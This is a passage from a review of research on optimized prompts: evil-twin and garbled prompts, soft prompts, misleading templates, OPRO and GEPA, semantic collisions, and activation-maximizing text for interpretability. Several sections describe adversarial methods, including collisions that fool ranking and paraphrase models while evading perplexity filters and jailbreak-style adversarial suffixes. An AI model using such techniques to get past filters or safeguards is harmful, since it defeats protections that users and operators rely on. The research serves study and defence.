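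They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the training data. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, but the average was about 303 because some had very many. Tokens with many substitutes are fillers, meaning that some token has to be in that position but it hardly matters which. This may explain why inserting the unknown-token marker did so much damage in the earlier experiment, since hundreds of ordinary tokens can work as a filler even when that marker does not. Tokens with few substitutes act as keywords, and their substitutes tend to be related in meaning, as "Iran" is to "Tehran".

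A few replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one jumbled prompt, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona. Only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In 59% of these cases, the new word in the continuation was closer in meaning to the replacement than the old word was, so the tendency is real but weak.

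Rakotonirina and colleagues could almost never delete or replace the last token of an optimized prompt without changing the continuation. This token usually forms a natural pair with the first word of the continuation. One prompt ends in "they", for example, and the model continues with "attack the body's own tissues". An optimized prompt can thus join smoothly to what follows even if its other tokens do not fit together. The order of those other tokens also matters, since shuffling them almost always destroyed the continuation.

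Rakotonirina and colleagues could also delete an average of 61% of the tokens in natural prompts without changing the continuation, often leaving something like a telegram. Since models respond this way to ordinary English, we don't need a separate mechanism to explain why they respond to keywords and filler.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, argue that such strings can preserve even the content of a whole sentence. They searched for garbled strings from which two models could reconstruct a given sentence, and asked five other models questions about its content. The sentences described invented entities, so the models could not answer from memory. Average accuracy was 98% with the original sentences, 80% with the garbled strings and 54% with the original words shuffled and some exclamation marks added. On simple arithmetic problems,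 the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%.

The comparison with shuffled words shows that the search added something beyond the vocabulary of the original. The keywords are less surprising, because the search starts from the shuffled words of the original sentence and its objective rewards strings that make the sentence recoverable. When Duan and colleagues barred the original words, the results were much worse. Their findings may not apply to an evil-twin search, which only has to match continuations.

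They also removed tokens one at a time and found that the original words generally affected the model's final state more than the noise around them did. Once the model had also processed the question, its state became much more similar to its state for the natural sentence. This fits the idea that the model uses context to help piece the keywords together. Without a relevant question, the same string might have a different effect.

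Garbled instructions can serve as training data. Duan and colleagues garbled 1,000 instructions that had good answers, then trained three models on the garbled versions with the original answers. In head-to-head comparisons, these models won between 47% and 52% of the time against models trained on the natural instructions. Models trained with random tokens or nothing in place of the instructions did much worse, so the garbled versions must have retained some useful information about each task.

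### Transfer between models

Many optimized prompts also work on models they were not optimized for, which suggests that their effect does not come only from an accident in one model's weights. Melamed and colleagues tried 100 evil twins made for Vicuna-7B on other chat models and had GPT-4 judge how well the responses answered the original prompts. Responses received the top rating for 71 of the twins on Vicuna-7B itself, 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku.

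The keyword reading easily explains this, since "aerate soil" means the same thing to all of these models. But these searches started from GPT-4's suggestions in plain English, and many of the evil twins still contain pieces of them, so the other models could be responding only to what is left of a readable prompt.

The Pythia experiments avoid this problem because the searches started from arbitrary tokens. Prompts found on the largest model tested (6.9 billion parameters) had an average divergence of 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest (70 million). Prompts found on the smallest model had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the largest. Melamed and colleagues conclude that prompts transfer well from larger models to smaller ones but badly from smaller models to larger ones.

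Most of this asymmetry disappears if one compares each imported prompt with the prompts found by the receiving model's own search. On the small model, prompts from the large one had a divergence about 35% higher than the small model's own prompts. On the large model, prompts from the small one had a divergence about 44% higher than the large model's own. The small model seems easier to match in general. The Pythia models also learned from the same text in the same order, so they could share quirks as well as word meanings. Transfer among them therefore does little to distinguish the two readings.

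Deng and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Prompts that RLPrompt learned on small models often worked as well or better on larger ones, while prompts learned on large models lost much of their accuracy on smaller ones. Deng and colleagues scored success at a task, where a larger model has an advantage with almost any reasonable prompt, whereas Melamed and colleagues measured how closely a prompt reproduces the effect of another prompt on the same model. Deng and colleagues also found that prompts transfer between RoBERTa, which fills in blanks, and GPT-2, which writes from left to right. They take this as evidence that different models share structures that respond to prompts, but the result does not show whether those structures correspond to what the words mean to people.

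I think the keyword reading explains more of the evidence, especially the related substitutes and the translated words. It still doesn't make the prompts legible. Rakotonirina and colleagues labeled the tokens in their own prompts as important or unimportant, and their labels matched the results: the important tokens had a median of 2 substitutes and the others had 15. But they could see the continuation when they chose the labels. It is much easier to recognize afterward that "Phoenix" goes with Arizona than to predict which sentence the model will write from "Phoenix" and a handful of fragments.

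## Readable prompts whose wording does not explain their effect

A prompt in good English can work even if the model doesn't do what it says, and even if the model does, that may not be why the prompt works. People tend to assume otherwise. The most extreme cases are soft prompts, which look like text only after someone decodes them.

### Soft prompts that decode to the wrong instruction

A language model starts by converting each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that researchers supply in place of tokens and adjust until the model does a task well, without changing the model's weights. One way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose vector is nearest.

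Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this reading can come out as almost anything. They picked a text in advance and trained a soft prompt of the same length to minimize

task loss + γ × distance from the chosen text

The distance is the squared distance between the soft prompt's vectors and the chosen text's vectors, divided by the number of tokens. γ was 0.01 in the main experiments.

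Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. Of the 62 chosen texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. When the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the soft prompts averaged 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for soft prompts trained without the distance term. Their decoded words overlapped with the chosen text by 98%. The average relative loss of accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 2.3% across the five tasks. One prompt that sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy decoded, word for word, to an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. To illustrate how a prompt's text can contradict its task, the researchers give a prompt that classifies sentiment but decodes to an instruction to reverse it.

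They also wrote true descriptions of each task and trained soft prompts to decode to these descriptions. The average loss was again about 1.5%, so a correct description was no better than an irrelevant one.

Their explanation is that each token is the nearest one to a whole region of vectors, so infinitely many soft prompts decode to the same text. They add that a soft prompt enters the network before the first layer, so all the later layers can amplify small differences between vectors. In line with this, the loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest.

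The decoded sentence therefore serves more as a label for the soft prompt than as a prompt itself. The soft prompt works because its vectors differ slightly from those of the words, and decoding discards this difference. Khashabi and colleagues note that a large γ can push the vectors all the way onto the chosen words, but that accuracy is then poor. Where the decoding was slightly off, the wrong word sometimes hinted at the task, as when "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep" in a prompt for rating films.

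### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

With an ordinary prompt, the model receives exactly the words that a person can read, but it may still not respond to their meaning. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this with a task in which a model reads two sentences and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the second follows from the first. They wrote more than 30 templates to go around the sentences:

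- Instructive templates asked the right question, for example whether "we are justified in saying" the second sentence.
- Moderately misleading templates asked a related question, such as whether the second sentence paraphrases the first.
- Extremely misleading templates asked something unrelated, such as whether the text is sports news.
- Irrelevant templates inserted a stray remark, such as a tip about boiling fish flakes for stock.
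- Null templates added nothing.

The models learned from 4 to 256 examples with each template. Irrelevant templates worked about as well as instructive ones in every model, including GPT-3, which saw 16 examples in its prompt instead of training on them. Null templates did much worse. The answer words mattered more than the templates. After 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the model ALBERT's median accuracy by 22 points, so the models were at least sensitive to the meaning of some words.

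A model that has seen 32 correct answers may not need an instruction, so the tests without examples are more informative. In those tests, most models scored only slightly above chance. The exceptions were the T0 models, which were trained to follow written instructions for many other tasks. The smallest T0 model did about equally well with instructive and misleading templates. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, was the only one to do significantly better with instructive templates than with every other kind.

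Even so, T0++ scored 78% when the template was a question about whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. Answering that question correctly would have given a score of only 52.7%, because all the sentences were grammatical. T0++ also scored 72% when the template was a remark that inflections are annoying and that Middle English thankfully got rid of most of them. Perhaps it could infer the task from two sentences and a request for "yes" or "no". Training on instructions had made meaning matter on average, but the effect of a particular prompt could still depend little on its meaning.

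Later models seem to follow bad instructions more faithfully. *ESPO* (2026) describes an experiment that began with a deliberately misleading prompt telling a model to lean toward "negative" when classifying tweets. Adding worked examples did not help, and scores stayed near 31%, which is probably lower than a model that ignored its instructions would have scored.

### Near-synonyms with very different scores

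A language model can also write the candidate prompts for an optimizer, which makes them fluent without a penalty for unnatural text. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method of this kind called OPRO. One model writes instructions, and another uses them to solve grade-school math problems from the GSM8K collection. At each step, the first model receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, along with three sample problems, and writes eight new instructions. The program scores these on about 260 problems, or 3.5% of the training set, and repeats the process for up to 200 steps.

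The best instruction for Google's PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The model solved 80.2% of the test problems with it and 34.0% without any instruction. The instruction also beat the well-known phrase "Let's think step by step" by about ten points on each of two other math collections, so the gain is unlikely to be an accident of the 260 problems.

The scores did not follow meaning closely, though. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. These scores differ from each other by at least 11 points. With 1,319 test problems, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, so the differences are real effects of wording.

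The position of the phrase may explain part of its effect. PaLM 2-L had not been trained to follow instructions, and Yang and colleagues put each phrase at the start of the model's answer, so it served more as an opening to continue than as a command. In another run, "The answer is" scored 33.3% on the training problems and "Let's do it:" scored 75.1%. Neither phrase contains any advice, but "The answer is" leads naturally to a bare number, while "Let's do it:" leads to a worked solution. A reader who knew how the phrases were used might predict that difference, but probably not the 22-point gap between the two "step by step" phrases.

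The related model text-bison, which did have instruction training, was less sensitive to wording. Three hand-written phrases scored from 58.8% to 71.8% on PaLM 2-L and from 59.1% to 65.6% on text-bison.

### How noise can pick the winner

Those differences held up on a large test set, but an optimizer selects prompts by their scores on a small training set. Yang and colleagues found that their chosen instructions often scored 5% to 20% higher on the training set than on the test set.

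Suppose a language model writes 20 fluent prompts, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and a program tests each on 50 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 points. If the errors in the scores are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 73% on average, which is 13 points above its true accuracy purely by chance.

Now suppose that one of the 20 prompts contains useful advice and has a true accuracy of 65%. It will come first only about 15% of the time. Otherwise, the program returns one of the 19 useless prompts. In practice, the program tests all the candidates on the same questions, and they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, which reduces the problem. Testing more candidates or using fewer questions makes it worse.

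*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the option with the best measured score has probably benefited from favorable noise, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. A gibberish string that wins by luck at least looks arbitrary, but candidates written by a language model all resemble sensible advice, so a person can easily find a reason why the lucky one worked.

### The Star Trek prompt

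*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) tested 60 combinations of encouraging phrases, such as "This will be fun!", on math problems from GSM8K, then had each of three models optimize its own prompt. The highest-scoring prompt for Llama2-70B asked the model to "plot a course through this turbulence" and supplied the opening words of its answer, "Captain's Log, Stardate". Battle and Gollapudi concluded that expressing a fondness for Star Trek can improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

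With the prompt, the model solved 66% of the 50 questions used to optimize the prompt, but only 52% of 50 other questions. With no system message, it had solved 60% of those other questions. The difference of four questions could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the Star Trek theme helped or hurt.

The best encouraging prompt had the opposite pattern. It scored 68% on the evaluation questions, the highest of the 60, but only 44% on the optimization questions. Each method therefore won on the questions used to choose its prompt. Battle and Gollapudi ranked the methods by the average of the two sets, which does not remove this bias.

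### New questions and new wording

A held-out set consists of questions that played no part in writing or choosing the prompt. It shows whether the gain is real. Rewording the prompt then shows whether a real gain depends on the exact words. Suppose the starting prompt has an accuracy of 60% and three optimized prompts each score 74% on the 50 questions used to select them:

| Prompt | 50 selection questions | 1,000 new questions | Reworded, on the new questions | Likely source of the original score |
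|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 60% | 60% | Luck |
| B | 74% | 70% | 61% | Particular wording |
| C | 74% | 70% | 69% | Meaning, or something else that the rewordings keep |

Experimenters need to test the rewordings on new questions. On the original 50, a reworded version of prompt A would also tend to fall back toward 60%, and they might mistake this drop for evidence of a hidden signal, even though prompt A has no effect to explain. They also need more than one rewording, because a single phrase can be unusually bad, as OPRO's scores show.

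A held-out set also has to be large enough to show differences between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 8.3 points on 120 new ones. If researchers use the held-out set to choose among prompts, it becomes another selection set.

### Prompts written by reflection

OPRO gives the language model that writes its instructions a score for each one, but no information about what went wrong. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides that information. Its optimizer runs a prompt on a few training tasks and gives a language model the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. The model diagnoses the failures in words and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, the optimizer adds it to a pool and scores it on a validation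 set.

To choose which prompt to revise next, the program favors prompts that score best on at least one validation task, even if their average is lower. This keeps several strategies in the pool. At the end, the program returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

On separate test tasks, this raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score across six benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%. The largest gain, from 38% to 69%, was on questions that require facts from several documents. It is easy to see how one optimized prompt for these questions could help. It explains that the first search often covers only one of the things involved, so the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the model should search for the region.

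Prompts written for the smaller model Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. One would expect this if the prompts contain sound advice about the tasks, although the two models could also respond to the prompts because of a shared quirk.

Prompts that look sensible can still lower a model's score. A variant of GEPA that merges parts of different candidates lowered Qwen3 8B's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 36.9% to 28.2%, even though the program had selected the prompts on a validation set. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score to search for prompts that made a model fail, they found a fluent one that kept the instructions and added harmless trivia. It cut a math score from 76% to 10%, a drop few readers would have predicted.

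Selection can also exaggerate a real gain. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a GEPA search that chose its prompt on 24 tasks. On 500 new tasks about other topics, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24. The paper attributes the difference to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge.

### Does the advice cause the gain?

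A gain on new questions shows that a prompt works, but its advice may not be the reason. If the advice were the reason, we would expect some kinds of advice to help more than others. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for such patterns in the logs of three optimizers, including GEPA, with models up to GPT-5.2. They had GPT-4o rate each prompt on features such as clarity and redundancy, then compared changes in these ratings with changes in accuracy.

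Of 60 associations in the main analysis, 11 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about three expected by chance. Only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests, both on tasks that require a sequence of steps. Accuracy changes were about 6 points worse for edits that added redundant material than for other edits, and about 6 points better for edits that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning. This is some, though not strong, evidence that content matters. Optimizers often change several things at once, and Gong and Wen do not claim that the edits caused the accuracy changes.

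To test whether the content of advice matters, an experiment can replace the advice and keep everything else the same. *SRPO* (2026) did this for a method that trains a model with written reflections on its attempts at problems. Reflections on the right problem raised scores by 7.5 points. Equally long reflections from unrelated problems were about as useful as none, and shuffling the words of the right reflections removed most of the benefit. So the content mattered here, but the reflections were part of training, and a fixed prompt might work differently.

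Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether prompts improve by drawing lessons from the training questions. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, they used an optimizer that revises prompts in response to written feedback, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model. In some runs they deliberately gave the optimizer wrong answers to the training questions, which should have made the prompts worse if they improved by learning from those questions. In the main tests, on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, they found no significant drop in performance. They could reliably detect only large effects, so a modest drop remains possible.

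Their explanation is that the optimized prompts mostly give general guidance, such as to reason in steps or to keep answers short enough to finish. The model may well follow this guidance, in which case its meaning causes the gain, but the prompts' detailed lessons may contribute little.

They also had a model rephrase the starting prompts without changing their meaning, and accuracy stayed about the same. So Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems much less sensitive to wording than PaLM 2-L was. But the starting prompts were short and plain, and rewording an optimized prompt might lower accuracy more.

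Melcer and colleagues separately tested the eight sections of a successful prompt for logic puzzles about who is lying, to find out what made it work. Only the third section had a clear effect. It told the model never to accept "unknown" too early, because the puzzles always have definite answers, but "unknown" is sometimes correct. The false claim came from a critic model's output during the optimization, which had wrongly required a definite answer.

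The false claim helped because Claude had been answering "unknown" too often. A reader could predict from the prompt that Claude would give this answer less often, but could not tell why that raised the score. On puzzles where "unknown" was usually right, the same sentence would probably lower the score.

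## Searching for text under a fluency penalty

An optimizer with a fluency penalty has a fixed target, but the text it produces can be about anything. The penalty that Melamed and colleagues tried on evil twins made them match the original prompts less closely and still didn't produce prose. Other researchers have pushed further toward fluency and sometimes obtained sentences a person could have written. Whether the meaning of such sentences explains their effect depends largely on what the search optimizes for.

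### Unrelated sentences that a model judges equivalent

Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, searched for texts that have nothing to do with a given text but that a model scores as similar to it. They call these texts semantic collisions. They tested models that decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, rank news articles by relevance to a query, choose a reply in a conversation, or pick the sentence that best summarizes an article. Given a text x, their program looks for a text c that maximizes

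(1 − β) × similarity(x, c) + β × log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of c under a language model and β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of fluency.

A paraphrase of x would often score well on both terms. To rule out paraphrases, Song and colleagues removed the content words of x from the vocabulary, along with 500 to 2,000 other words that the model scored as most similar to x. They checked the results with BERTScore, an automatic measure of the similarity between two texts. The average score was negative for every kind of collision and positive for genuine matches.

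They compared three versions of the search. The unconstrained version ignores fluency, and its output is nonsense. It treats each position as an adjustable blend of all the words in the vocabulary, improves the blend by following the gradient, and then converts it into actual words.

The regularized version adds the fluency term to the same search. It also restricts part of the text to very common words, because language models assign high probability to repeated common words. A typical result is a few odd words followed by a long run of "to".

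The natural version generates text from left to right. At each step it shifts a language model's next-word predictions toward words that raise the similarity score, so each word is at least fairly likely after the ones before it.

The table shows each version's success rate and how much genuine text a perplexity filter would throw away with its threshold set to catch 90% of the collisions.

| Task (measure of success) | Unconstrained: success | Regularized: success | Natural: success | Unconstrained: genuine text lost | Regularized: genuine text lost | Natural: genuine text lost |
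|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, news (judged a paraphrase) | 97.8% | 81.0% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Paraphrases, web questions (judged a paraphrase) | 97.3% | 91.1% | 88.8% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 20.5% |
| News search (article enters top 10) | 49.9% | 20.6% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 29.3% | 13.7% |
| Conversation (ranked first) | 99.8% | 92.9% | 86.0% | 5.2% | 76.5% | 93.8% |
| Summaries (ranked first) | 99.4% | 90.7% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 52.8% | 59.8% |

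The filter separates unconstrained collisions from human writing almost perfectly, but its usefulness varies for natural collisions. It was useless for the news paraphrases and the conversations, where it lost 95% and 94% of the genuine texts, because discarding 90% of all texts at random would lose only 90% of the genuine ones. It worked much better on news search, where natural collisions were also least successful. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov found in *Adversarial Decoding* (2024) that low perplexity does not get a text past every kind of filter.

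Natural collisions show that a readable text can have an effect that does not follow from its meaning. They don't show how often an optimizer would produce such a text, because Song and colleagues deliberately removed the words that a meaningful answer would need. Unconstrained collisions, which were optimized without regard to fluency, were nonsense but scored higher in similarity on average than genuine matches on every task. Natural collisions scored lower than genuine matches on every task except conversation, so a fluent search with the full vocabulary might have settled on a real paraphrase in many cases.

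The collisions also transferred poorly to other models. Of the natural collisions found for a paraphrase model built on BERT, 41% worked on another model that started from the same BERT weights, but none worked on a model built on RoBERTa. Evil twins, by contrast, often worked on unrelated chat models, probably because they contained usable keywords. The collisions had related words removed, and their remaining effect seems to have depended on features of one set of weights.

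### Making text harder to translate

The same approach can help test translation systems. The best systems now get nearly identical scores on standard tests, so *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) alters English test sentences to make them harder to translate. The program uses Sentinel, a model that reads only the English sentence and predicts how good its translations will be.

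One version of the program replaces whole words with others. Its objective combines Sentinel's prediction with the output of a classifier that checks whether the sentence is grammatical. The other version first searches over word fragments as well as whole words, which makes the text harder but often turns it into nonsense. It then runs a second search that swaps tokens only to lower the text's perplexity under the language model Qwen 2.5-72B.

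One text began as "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." The first phase turned it into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today." The second phase produced "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The estimated difficulty rose from 53% for the original to 71% for the final version. The second phase's objective includes neither the original subject nor the difficulty, so any difficulty remained only because the search started from a difficult text.

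That example reads well, but most did not. Human raters scored versions of 25 texts from 1 to 5 for grammar and for how likely they would be to appear online:

| Version | Average perplexity | Grammar | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Whole-word search | 224.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Two-phase search | 68.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The two-phase texts are as fluent as the originals when measured by perplexity, but people rated them the worst of the three. The whole-word texts have more than three times the perplexity, but people rated them slightly better than the two-phase texts.

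Both searches made the texts harder to translate. On an automatic quality measure that runs from 0 to 1, average scores fell from 0.93 to 0.86 for the whole-word texts and to 0.82 for the two-phase texts. Asking Qwen to replace two words also gave 0.86, with a grammar rating of 3.8. Human ratings of the translations fell from 3.8 for the originals to 3.5 and 3.4 for the two searches, but translations of Qwen's edits were rated 3.9. The margins of error were about 0.3, so the human ratings are only weak evidence for any of these differences.

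A reader can partly explain why these texts are difficult. In one, a "lifetime manufacturer joist" covers a pump, and the translation left out "joist". Anyone could see that the word does not belong there and might confuse a translator, but it would be harder to guess that the system would drop it instead of translating it literally.

### Text that activates one feature

This kind of search can also help show what a part of a model responds to. With image models, researchers can start from noise and adjust the pixels until a chosen unit is as active as possible, a method called feature visualization or "dreaming". This is harder with text because a small change to a word's vector does not usually produce another word's vector. Researchers usually run the model over a large collection of text instead and list the passages that activate the unit most, but this can find only patterns that the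 collection contains.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted greedy coordinate gradient to this purpose. Their program maximizes

activation(text) − λ × average surprise per token

where the average surprise, or cross-entropy, is the logarithm of the text's perplexity. Since the best value of λ differs between features, the program maintains eight texts, each with its own λ. In every round it makes 32 variants of each text by swapping single tokens, then chooses the best variant for each λ from the whole pool. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one text and starts again from that one, because such searches easily get stuck.

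The search produces texts ranging from fluent ones with a weak effect to garbled ones with a strong effect. Thompson and colleagues, for example, searched for texts that make the model Pythia-12B predict "dog" as the next word. They barred the search from using "dog", which it would otherwise tend to repeat. One result, "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", makes "dog" the most probable next word, and a reader who knows that "animaux" is French for "animals" might well have guessed it. Its perplexity of 91 is not especially high for such a short text. Twelve-token pieces of ordinary text average about 40, and 121 is one standard deviation above that average. Another result, "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", favors "dog" by a wider margin but has a perplexity of 208.

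An optimized text may also work through an unexpected sense of a word. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) used the same search to change one sentence in a short story so that a particular word would come next. In one story, economic experts assess a politician's healthcare plan, and the aim was to make them find it "rash" instead of "sound". The search inserted a sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely, but in the sense of a skin condition. The effect comes from the meaning of "shingles", but not from anything the sentence adds to the story. In 8 of the 20 stories that Graham and colleagues inspected, the search simply inserted the target word.

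Among texts within a set range of fluency, GPT-4o's sentences had a stronger effect than the search's on 87.5% of the stories. When the goal was to activate a feature inside a model, the search did better than GPT-4o on 97% of features. A writer can work out what sort of sentence would lead to "rash", but for an internal feature has only a label and some examples to work from, and these may be incomplete.

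### Why stronger penalties hinder the search

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested these methods on a larger scale, using 486 features from six layers of the model Gemma 2 2B. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal state into many parts, each of which ideally represents one pattern. Cardoso and colleagues chose features that vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to a single token or a longer passage.

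ADAPT starts by building several short texts from words to which the model assigns high probability. It then improves them with two kinds of swap, one guided by the gradient and the other by the model's predictions. It keeps the texts derived from each starting text separate, so that an early success from one does not displace the others. ADAPT produced a higher activation than greedy coordinate gradient on 70% of features, and higher than Thompson and colleagues' method on 79%.

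Plain greedy coordinate gradient also produced higher activation than Thompson and colleagues' fluent method on 63% of features. Counting only activation puts the fluent method at a disadvantage, because the plain search made six separate attempts solely to raise activation, while the fluent method used part of its search to find more fluent variants.

A fluency penalty could still have helped an imperfect search by keeping it away from gibberish, so Cardoso and colleagues tested this directly. They added the penalty to greedy coordinate gradient at four strengths and ran it on 50 features, most of them difficult. Activations fell as the penalty got stronger.

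Thompson and colleagues had suggested a likely reason. If an important word is two tokens long, the program has to insert them one at a time. The first swap leaves a fragment that is unlikely and ineffective, so the program rejects the swap and never reaches the complete word. ADAPT reduces this problem by starting with a weak penalty and strengthening it later.

Graham and colleagues tried to make larger jumps possible. In one variant, GPT-4o periodically rewrites the candidates in better English. In another, the program keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus a few others, and a second model fills in the rest. These variants improved modestly on the original method, beating it on 57% and 60% of features.

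### Does fluent text describe a feature better?

For this purpose, a text is useful if a person can tell from it what the feature responds to, and fluency does not necessarily help with that. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". A fluent text, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", gave an activation of 7.3. The strongest text they found, "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,", gave 10.2, and a person can tell from this text, too, what the neuron responds to. They also found through the search that the neuron responds to the Spanish word "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple", which a scan of ordinary text might easily miss.

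Fluent text can even obscure which words a neuron responds to by surrounding them with plausible ones. For another neuron, the best text with a perplexity below 100 was "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or". It is readable, but it is hard to tell which part matters. To find out, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token and measured how far the activation fell.

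Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters, one of whom was an author, to rate texts for 60 features on a scale from "no discernible pattern" to "obvious". Adding a fluency penalty to greedy coordinate gradient made no significant difference to the ratings. Texts with higher activation tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.65. ADAPT's texts received the best ratings, but ADAPT differs from the other methods in several ways, including its own late fluency penalty. The raters also saw an explanation of each feature and examples of text that activates it, so they were judging whether a text fitted a known pattern, which is easier than discovering the pattern from the text.

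Optimized texts can still correct a mistaken description of a feature. Graham and colleagues found a feature whose label in Neuronpedia, a public catalog, was misleading. Texts that GPT-4o wrote from the label activated the feature weakly, while the optimized texts showed that it responds mostly to the number "1".

A stronger test of description is whether someone who sees only the text can identify the feature. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, using a trained writer model instead of a search. The writer model is given a direction in another model's internal state and produces text. It is rewarded according to how closely that model's state aligns with the direction when it processes the text. Training used no KL penalty or fluency term, yet the texts stayed fluent, perhaps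 because the writer model began as a language model and was first trained on real passages.

A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read texts optimized for 334 directions that stood for known concepts and chose each direction's concept from ten options. It was right 94% of the time after one text and 96% after eight, compared with 61% when it saw the eight best passages from a collection of 10 million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol was not the model that the writer had trained against, so it probably relied on what the texts meant and not on quirks of that model.

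The optimized texts were less useful for describing the full range of a feature. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe each of 512 features from either the optimized texts or passages found in the collection. Another model used the description to pick out new passages that activate the feature. It recognized 38% of them with descriptions based on optimized texts and 71% with descriptions based on found passages. The descriptions from optimized texts were narrow, though they led to fewer false alarms. The reward favors the single best-aligned text, so the writer produces several versions of one idea and misses others.

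A unit's strongest response can also be a poor guide to its usual behavior. In Thompson and colleagues' "example" neuron, activations above 5 come almost only from such phrases, but many unrelated texts produce lower activations. Someone who saw only the maximizing texts would think the neuron more specialized than it is.

### Why low perplexity is not readability

Perplexity often agrees with human judgments of fluency. Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate the fluency of 80 sentences from four methods, and the ranking by average rating had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by cross-entropy. But those sentences ranged from completely unnatural to perfectly fluent, and perplexity easily separates gibberish from good prose. It is less reliable among texts that an optimizer has already pushed to a normal perplexity, as the human ratings of Kalikman and colleagues' two-phase texts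 show.

Repetition is the simplest way to lower perplexity without making a text more readable. Suppose ten tokens produce the desired effect, and the language model gives each a probability of one in 1,000. Their perplexity is 1,000, so a filter would flag them. Appending ten repetitions of a common word, each with a probability of 0.9, lowers the perplexity of the whole text to about 33, although the first ten tokens are no more readable than before.

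The counting bound allows about 101 bits for twenty tokens with a perplexity of 33. The repeated words use almost none of these bits, so the ten unusual tokens can use about 100. This is why Graham and colleagues set a lower limit on cross-entropy as well as an upper one when selecting texts for comparison.

Blocking repetition would not remove the problem, because a language model's probabilities only approximate a human reader's expectations. The model will mistakenly assign high probability to some texts. These rarely appear in ordinary writing, so they hardly affect the correlation between perplexity and human ratings, but an optimizer that lowers perplexity searches for them. Adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to a request to override a model's training, provide an example. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) found that suffixes with low perplexity under one model could still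 be senseless to people, and that averaging the scores of several models reduced this mismatch.

A better language model should also make fewer such mistakes. In their work on features, Thompson and colleagues found that scoring fluency with a larger model produced texts that people could understand more easily, but took more computation. Measuring fluency with a model that played no part in the optimization is also safer. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did this with Gemma-4-31B, which assigned slightly higher probability to their writer's texts than to the human passages whose internal states the writer had received. But when another language model compared the texts with those passages, it rated the writer's texts at least as coherent in only 67% of cases.

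## Agents trained to succeed by talking to each other

A search program changes a prompt but not the model that reads it. When two models train together on a task that requires them to communicate, the reader changes too, as in the pair that describes internal states. The two models can then start using words in ways that only they share. Suppose one model describes pictures, the other picks the matching picture, and both earn a reward when the pick is right. If the first happens to write "punk" for a child and the second happens to pick a picture of a child, the reward strengthens both habits. Researchers call this mutual adjustment co-adaptation.

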